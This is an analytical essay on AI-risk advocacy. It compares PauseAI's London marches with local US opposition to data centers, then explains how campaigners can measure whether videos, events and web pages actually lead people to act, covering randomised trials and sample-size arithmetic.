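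PauseAI's British branch marched again on 21 November, this time to Downing Street. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported a crowd of "hundreds". A correspondent for TASS, the Russian state news agency, estimated about 1,000, according to Подмосковье сегодня's Russian news report *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу»*. TASS may have had its own reasons to make a London protest look large. Extinction was prominent on the placards and in the marchers' comments reported in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, so such warnings can evidently bring some hundreds of people onto the street.

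The most common comparison is with Americans who oppose data centers. Most of the figures people cite come from Data Center Watch, which tracks the political risks to these projects and sells detailed reports about them, so it has a commercial interest in the opposition looking important.

| Period | Projects that opponents blocked or delayed | Active opposition groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to early 2025 | $18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed | 142 in 24 states |
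| January to March 2026 | At least 75, worth about $130 billion | 833 in 49 states |
| April to June 2026 | 45, worth $68 billion | 843 in 49 states |

The first row comes from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. The second comes from the group's *Q1 2026* (2026) and its longer summary of the same report. The third comes from Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

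These totals are easy to misquote. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that towns "stopped" $130 billion of construction in early 2026, but Data Center Watch counted projects that opponents had blocked or delayed. In Data Center Watch's first report, delayed projects made up nearly three-quarters of the value. Some delays also have causes other than opposition. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cites an estimate that half of the projects due to open in 2026 will be late, and gives trouble getting electricity as a big reason.

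The number of groups also almost stopped growing between March and June, while the value of disrupted projects halved. Heatmap, a climate news organisation that separately counts outright cancellations after local opposition, found at least $260 billion worth in the first nine months of 2026, half of it between July and September (Random Lengths News, *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026). So opponents are still winning, even though growth in the number of groups has slowed.

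A single meeting is a better comparison for one march than 843 groups of unknown size, some of which may be just a Facebook page and a few neighbours. In February 2026, the same month as the first London march, more than 300 people came to a city council meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, in a room built for 80. They objected to a proposal for a fairly small data center, which had become public less than two weeks earlier. The council voted unanimously to remove data centers from the plan for the site and restore a park, Jefferson Public Radio reports.

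New Brunswick has about 55,000 residents, so if most of the crowd lived there, it was roughly 0.5% of the city. The 300 people at PauseAI's march were 0.003% of Greater London's population of about nine million. A fairer comparison for PauseAI is with the people who had already heard the argument and cared about it. ControlAI alone had about 50,000 British subscribers, and 300 would be 0.6% of that list. New Brunswick's ordinary residents therefore turned out at about the rate a campaign might hope for from its own supporters.

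### What explains the difference

Local stakes are the obvious explanation. Data Center Watch's first report lists electricity bills, water, noise, property values and green space as common reasons for opposition. This explanation can still hold even though only 8% of Americans who oppose data centers live near one, according to a report cited by Fortune (2026). That figure describes opinions about existing centers, while people who fill a council chamber are usually fighting a proposed one and may live next to the site. People can also pay higher electricity bills without living near a data center.

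Some places have paused data center development before anyone proposed a project there. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes a six-month moratorium in Harpersville, Alabama, which had received no proposal but acted after developers approached neighbouring towns. An Arkansas county imposed a moratorium until 2031 because its water supply was short. People in these places had a stake in what might come next, much as people do with advanced AI, but they also had a local government that could act at its next meeting.

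That second condition probably matters at least as much as the stake. According to Heatmap's data, about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled, so a resident who gives up an evening has a real chance of winning and will know the result within weeks. The February marchers in London wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to support a pause publicly, but those executives did not have to respond at all.

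Existing ties are harder to assess. Neighbours already know one another from schools and churches, and New Brunswick had an experienced community activist in Ben Dziobek. Some energy commentators say that national environmental funders are behind groups that look spontaneous, and a developer in Utah claimed that opponents had been bused in. Even if some of that is true, established organisations are also a kind of existing tie, and PauseAI has been able to build such ties only since 2023. Nobody seems to have surveyed people at these council meetings to ask who invited them, though such a study would be cheap and useful.

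Better information explains little of the gap. The New Brunswick residents had under two weeks to learn about the project, and they needed an address and the date of a meeting. One of the November marchers in London, by contrast, described to a reporter how AI could go from human level to superintelligence within a year or two. Information still played some part in both cases, since people had to hear about the events before they could attend.

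News of dramatic events doesn't seem to be enough either. In 2025 Social Change Lab argued in Waging Nonviolence that a movement needs shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders, resources and a political opening, and that AI had not yet had a trigger event. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like a good candidate. The march that November was perhaps up to three times the size of February's, but still small for London.

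We can't say how much each cause contributes, because data center campaigns tend to have all of them and PauseAI has hardly any. The places that acted before anyone proposed a data center offer a partial test. They had no specific threat but did have a council that could decide, and at least some of them mobilised. This suggests that someone making a resource about AI risk might first look for the nearest decision readers could win, such as a school board's vote on chatbots, and then work on explaining the danger better.

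A group formed to stop one building also loses its reason to exist once it wins. Data Center Watch does see signs of more durable opposition, with statewide organisations joining in and communities copying one another's methods. In July 2026 opponents held 142 protests in 42 states in a single weekend. In Britain, Pull the Plug seems to be planning for lasting involvement. Its sign-up page for a march on 5 December 2026, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, asks people whether they would also like to help with planning, outreach, fundraising or an event at their university. Adding that question takes very little work, and organisers can use the answers to decide whom to phone first.

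### What involvement costs

Staying involved takes up people's evenings and sometimes damages their reputations. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* describes the fear of ridicule and quotes Jeff Clune, an AI researcher, who said it had been almost dangerous for one's career to admit to being worried. It also describes the stress and anxiety of writing about the subject, which came partly from fear of the end of the world and partly from the pressure to do something about it. It warns that taking the risk seriously can feel like a cancer diagnosis. As a remedy, PauseAI recommends taking action, such as writing a letter or joining a group.

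Activism may improve people's mood in the short term. Klar and Kasser (2009) had students write to their university cafeteria, and those who wrote about ethical food felt slightly more alive afterwards than those who wrote about tastier food. Years of campaigning, however, can lead to burnout. Paul Gorski (2019) interviewed 30 American racial justice activists who had burned out, and they blamed conflict with other activists as well as exhaustion and attacks from opponents. AI campaigners may be at similar risk, since many believe time is short and every free hour counts, but there seems to be no comparable study of them.

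A resource that invites people into a group should therefore describe the work honestly, including how many hours it takes and whom to talk to when it gets too much. The group can offer fixed-term jobs, such as running the mailing list for three months, and find the next person before the first is tired. Members of a campaign for a global pause are more likely to need someone to tell them that they can take the summer off, because they have no set decision date, unlike opponents of a data center, who usually know when the council will vote.

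## Testing whether the resource changed what people did

Suppose 1,200 people use the page about Senate Bill 212 to email their senators. Some of them would have written anyway, because a newspaper covered the bill or a friend asked them to. The page's counterfactual effect is the number of emails people sent only because of it, which the total alone doesn't measure. Funders usually see even weaker evidence, such as the number of views.

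The table ranks the common measures from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | What it can establish | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Views | The video started playing | Many viewers leave within seconds |
| Watch time | People stayed | They may stay because it is entertaining, and a long video collects more minutes |
| Belief change | People answered differently afterwards | The change may fade, or people may give the answer they think is wanted |
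| Stated intention | People expect to act | In the AI petition survey, about one in fifteen of those who said they would sign did |
| Clicks | The request attracted interest | Curious people click too, and many abandon the form |
| Verified action (an act confirmed by a record) | Somebody did it | Some would have done it anyway |
| Counterfactual effect | The resource caused extra acts | It may not hold for a different audience or a later month |

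Views became a weaker measure on 24 August 2026, when YouTube began counting a view from the first frame, even if the video started automatically when someone's cursor was over the thumbnail (YouTube, 2026). The old kind of view is now called an "engaged view". A fair comparison between a video from 2025 and one from late 2026 uses engaged views for the newer one, because its total views would make it look more popular than it was.

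A resource that teaches people more or changes their opinions more won't necessarily get more of them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 versions of their persuasive AI conversations and found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a version raised support for a petition and how much it raised signing. The versions that people said taught them most also changed their opinions most (a correlation of 0.87), but they produced no more signatures. Fifteen versions are too few to prove that the effects on opinions and signatures are unrelated, since the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.5.

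Unlike the other measures, counterfactual effect requires a comparison with people who didn't get the resource. Researchers can make that comparison for beliefs or clicks as well, so a randomised trial must record people's actions to show that the resource made them act.

### The quality-adjusted viewer minute

People who fund AI safety videos have tried to improve on view counts. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, published in September 2025, proposed a unit called the quality-adjusted viewer minute (QAVM). Marcus Abramovitch worked on it with Austin Chen of Manifund, which funds such videos. They wanted a figure that donors could compare across channels, much as health charities compare treatments by the healthy years they add per dollar. The formula is

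$$\text{QAVM} = \text{views} \times \text{length} \times \text{share watched} \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m$$

The factor $Q_a$ is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population and higher for people with more influence or an important career decision ahead of them. $Q_f$ is how well the video conveys its message compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber. $Q_m$ is how closely the message matches the rater's own values, from −1 for the opposite message to 1 for a perfect match. If a creator didn't supply viewing data, Abramovitch generally assumed that people watched 33% of each video.

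The post also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. A commenter there applied the formula to *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, which had 507,000 views. Before the quality factors, and with a third of the film watched, this gives

$$507{,}000 \times 27 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 4{,}563{,}000 \text{ viewer minutes}$$

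The film won a $20,000 prize. If it cost about that much to make, it earned 228 viewer minutes per dollar. Abramovitch estimates that advertising a video on YouTube buys about 8 minutes per dollar, and that paying people the average world wage to watch would buy 10.

The quality factors can easily change this verdict. Michaël Trazzi, who runs the channel The Inside View, objected when Abramovitch's factors for it multiplied to 0.2. Trazzi's own estimate was 6 × 0.45 × 1, or 2.7. Applied to *Writing Doom*, the two scores would give 46 and 616 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, respectively. Abramovitch reports 150 to 300 for good channels, so the same film would be either a poor purchase or one of the best available. Abramovitch invited readers to replace his factors with their own, but a funder who sees only the final number won't know how much it depends on opinion.

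Miles also disputed the data. He calculated that the post had overestimated his funding and left out most of the time people spent watching his videos, which understated his cost-effectiveness at least twelvefold. Chen replied that the cost estimate was probably meant to include income Miles had given up as well as grants. Errors like these are easier to fix than disagreements about quality.

The most serious objection to viewer minutes is that they measure attention rather than results. One commenter compared them to counting bednets distributed instead of malaria cases averted. Bednet counts are more informative, though, because trials have measured how much illness bednets prevent, so a charity can estimate cases averted from the number of nets it distributes. Nobody can yet estimate how many letters or career changes result from a given number of minutes of AI safety video.

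Abramovitch largely accepts the point, replying that funders want to pay for career changes, protests and letters to the government, and that minutes are an imperfect proxy for engagement. He defended the proxy by asking when anyone had ever taken action because of a video lasting under a minute. That is a fair reason to prefer long videos to very short ones, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two long ones.

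Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, gives a counterexample. A small channel called Siliconversations made a video devoted entirely to getting viewers to email their representatives with ControlAI's tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations, a much larger channel, had 1.4 million views but, Trazzi believes, produced far fewer emails. Ranking the two videos by attention would almost certainly put the one that produced fewer emails first.

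Trazzi proposes multiplying views by completed acts per view instead of by minutes. Since views cancel out, this amounts to counting acts and weighting them by quality. This is a clear improvement, but a count of acts can overstate how many people acted. Users of ControlAI's tools usually send about five messages each, so those 2,000 emails may have come from only 400 people. A film that starts someone on a three-year path to a research job would also score zero, as Trazzi acknowledges.

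### Two videos with millions of views

80,000 Hours has been unusually open about the figures for its YouTube channel, AI in Context. Chana Messinger's *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025) reports on one video about a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, and another about xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

| | Superintelligence | MechaHitler |
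|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Likes | 363,000 | 156,000 |
| Comments | 35,000 | 14,500 |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost, with staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The likes, comments and subscriptions are the only figures on what viewers did next, and all of these actions are free and take seconds. Subscribing is the most useful, because it gives the channel another chance to ask viewers for something. Messinger writes that the team has no good data on who is watching or whether the videos change behaviour. The team wants viewers to act on what they have learned but isn't sure what to ask them to do, and action will be hard to measure until the team decides.

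Messinger also tries to compare watching the videos with reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely to belong to the organisation's target audience and probably engage less deeply than readers, but more of them would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. She estimates that an hour of viewing is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour of reading. The equivalent of one reading hour therefore cost between 33 cents and $33 for the superintelligence video, and between $1.17 and $117 for the other video.

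Messinger says that even at 1/300, the cost is towards the low end for programmes 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile, which may be a good reason to keep making videos. But the hundredfold range reflects a judgement about what an hour is worth, so more viewing data won't narrow it. The team could narrow it by asking viewers and readers to do the same thing and counting how many in each group do it.

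80,000 Hours already measures results more directly in another programme, its job board. Its *Half-year update* reports that the organisation surveyed 91 employers about the board and learned of around 181 new placements attributable to it. For the MechaHitler video, the update reports views and a recommendation from a famous YouTuber. Placements are easier to trace because employers know whom they hired, though some of those people would have found the job, or an equally good one, without the board.

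### The Harvard event

The most detailed study of a single event about extinction risk measures belief. The event took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience had the last 13 minutes.

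*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk, and was co-written by the speaker. People answered the same anonymous questions on their phones before and after the talk. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

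| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the risk at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The rise in the median from 50% to 70% exaggerates how much people's estimates changed. Of the 89 people, 54 (61%) gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the study used the midpoint of each. The median is the middle person's answer, so it jumped 20 points when a few people moved up a range. The mean, which rose about six points, is a better summary.

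The talk seems to have influenced newcomers to the subject most, although the groups are small. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

The study has no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments. As Kestin and Soares acknowledge, people may feel they ought to give a higher number after an hour with a persuasive speaker. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if some of them left unconvinced, the results overstate the rise. A better design would compare two audiences. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered a survey before and after reading one of five packets of articles, one of which was about severe risks from AI. If answers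 rise whatever people read, we can't attribute the rise to the articles about risk.

There was also no follow-up, so the surveys only show what people thought that evening, and persuasion often fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) re-surveyed 2,782 people five to ten months after an AI or a skilled human had tried to change their minds. The AI's effect had shrunk substantially, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate study of donations, neither the AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision roughly four and a half months later.

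Kestin and Soares also did not record whether anyone donated, joined a group or wrote to a politician. This matters even more because 93% of the audience already thought the risk should be a global priority when they arrived, so a lack of belief was evidently not what kept most of them from acting. An organiser could learn more from a similar event by putting one specific request on the last slide and counting how many people had completed it a month later.

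### A trial that a website can run

The easiest trial splits visitors at random between two versions of a page. The site's software picks a version as the page loads and stores the choice, so people who return on the same device see the same version. Each version has its own link to the email tool, which counts how many people finished through each link.

Testing two requests against each other shows which works better, but not whether the article above them adds anything. To test the article, the maker can give half the visitors the full article followed by the request, and the other half only the request with a three-sentence explanation. This is also a direct test of the information-deficit model. If both halves write letters at the same rate, the full article isn't producing more letters from these visitors than the short explanation, though it may affect them in other ways.

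A campaign with a mailing list can also compare the resource with no resource, by sending it to a random half of the list and making the other half wait two months. People in the waiting half who write on their own initiative won't use the campaign's tool, so the tool's records will exaggerate the effect. A petition that publishes its signatories' names avoids this problem, because the campaign can check the published names for people from both halves.

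The rate should include everyone assigned to a version, not just those who finished reading. Otherwise, a page that drives away all but its keenest readers will seem effective. The maker should also choose the main measure and the end date before the test starts. Someone who keeps checking the results and stops as soon as one version is ahead will often pick a version that was ahead only by chance.

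A test should measure the action the campaign needs people to take. In their first study, Hackenburg and colleagues also let people raise money for the petition's sponsor by clicking a screen up to 100 times. The conversations had greatly increased signing, but they added only 2.3 clicks, and that gain was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. A resource that persuades people to sign a petition may do much less to get them to do something tedious.

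A month is probably long enough to wait for the first act, because most online responses come quickly. Corpus and colleagues found that 99% of Change.org petitions that ever received a comment got the first one within a month. To see whether the effect lasts, the campaign can send both groups a new request six or eight weeks later and count again. It must follow up everyone, including the people who ignored the first request. If one version persuaded many lukewarm readers to sign, its signers will look less committed later, even though that version did more good. Another advantage of a mailing list is that the campaign already has everyone's address.

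### How many people the trial needs

Two conventions determine the size of a trial. The 5% significance level means that if the versions were equally good, chance would produce a "significant" difference only one time in twenty. A power of 80% means that if the difference is real and as large as expected, the trial will detect it four times in five. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

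$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. To tell a 3% rate from a 4% rate,

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0291 + 0.0384)}{0.0001} \approx 5{,}300$$

The trial therefore needs about 10,600 people who reach the request. In the earlier invented example, 40% of visitors got that far, so the site would need about 26,500 visitors. If it had to pay 50 cents for each one, they would cost about $13,000.

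The size of the expected difference matters far more than anything else the maker can control.

| Rate with the old version | Rate with the new version | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 750 |
| 3% | 4% | 5,300 |
| 3% | 3.5% | 19,700 |
| 0.3% | 0.4% | 54,700 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people. It therefore makes sense to test big changes, such as asking readers to take a different action or using a much shorter form, and to choose small details like the button's colour by taste.

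Even a successful trial gives only a rough estimate of the gain. If the observed rates were 3% and 4%, with 5,300 people in each group, the true gain could be between about 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points. This is precise enough to choose the better version, but not to promise a funder a third more letters.

### Options for small projects

Most organizations working on AI risk will never have 10,600 people reach a request in the time they have, but they can test an earlier and more common step, such as clicking a link. Telling a 10% click rate from a 13% one takes about 1,800 people per group. Clicks are weaker evidence that people changed what they did, so organizations should keep counting completed acts as well.

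Several small groups could also run the same test and combine their results. Five organisations with 2,000 readers each would come close to the required number. They would have to agree on the two versions beforehand. They would also have to include every group's data, because leaving out disappointing results would make the combined result too favourable.

An event with 180 people is big enough to test a change that has a large effect. For example, the organisers could phone a random half of the audience the following week and send the other half the usual email. With 90 people in each half, they would have a good chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 18% in the share who come to a first meeting. Personal contact might produce a rise that large, but a new headline almost certainly wouldn't.

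When random assignment is impossible, separate links for the newsletter, the video and the talk at least show which one brought in the people who acted. The maker can also phone ten of those people and ask what they had planned to do before they saw the resource. People overestimate how much they would have done anyway, or give too much credit to whoever is asking, so their answers can't produce a reliable number. But the answers can show that a resource mostly reaches people who were already active.

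Some projects shouldn't run a trial. If a volunteer wrote a page in a weekend and no result would make her change it, counting completed actions is enough.

### Harms to measure

A trial should also check for harm, because a page can lead people to write more letters and still do damage. Distress is the most obvious risk with material about extinction. A survey right after reading will mostly pick up the alarm the writer intended, so it is more useful to ask both groups a few weeks later whether worry about AI has disturbed their sleep or work, and to tell them where to get help if it has.

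Rare harms are easy to miss. If none of 300 readers reports serious distress, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 1,000 people in an audience of 100,000. The maker should therefore read complaints individually instead of waiting for a statistically significant difference.

An average can hide polarisation. If a video raises support for a safety law by six points among Democrats and lowers it by six points among Republicans, average support may not change, but the law has become harder to pass. Researchers should report the effect for each party and include enough people from both to measure it.

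Some loss of trust shows up as unsubscriptions and complaints, which mailing software already counts for both groups. A follow-up survey could also ask people whether they would avoid the campaign in future, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did. In their study, the people who saw the most risk in AI reacted most negatively to the idea of a campaign contacting them through a chatbot. AI safety organizations most want to keep these readers, so an organization testing AI-written messages should check how existing supporters react as well as how many new people act.

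Staff in lawmakers' offices can lose patience too, and website data won't show it. After a campaign, the organizers should phone two or three of the offices that received letters and ask what the staff thought of them. If the staff have started filtering the letters out, the organizers need to know before they send more.
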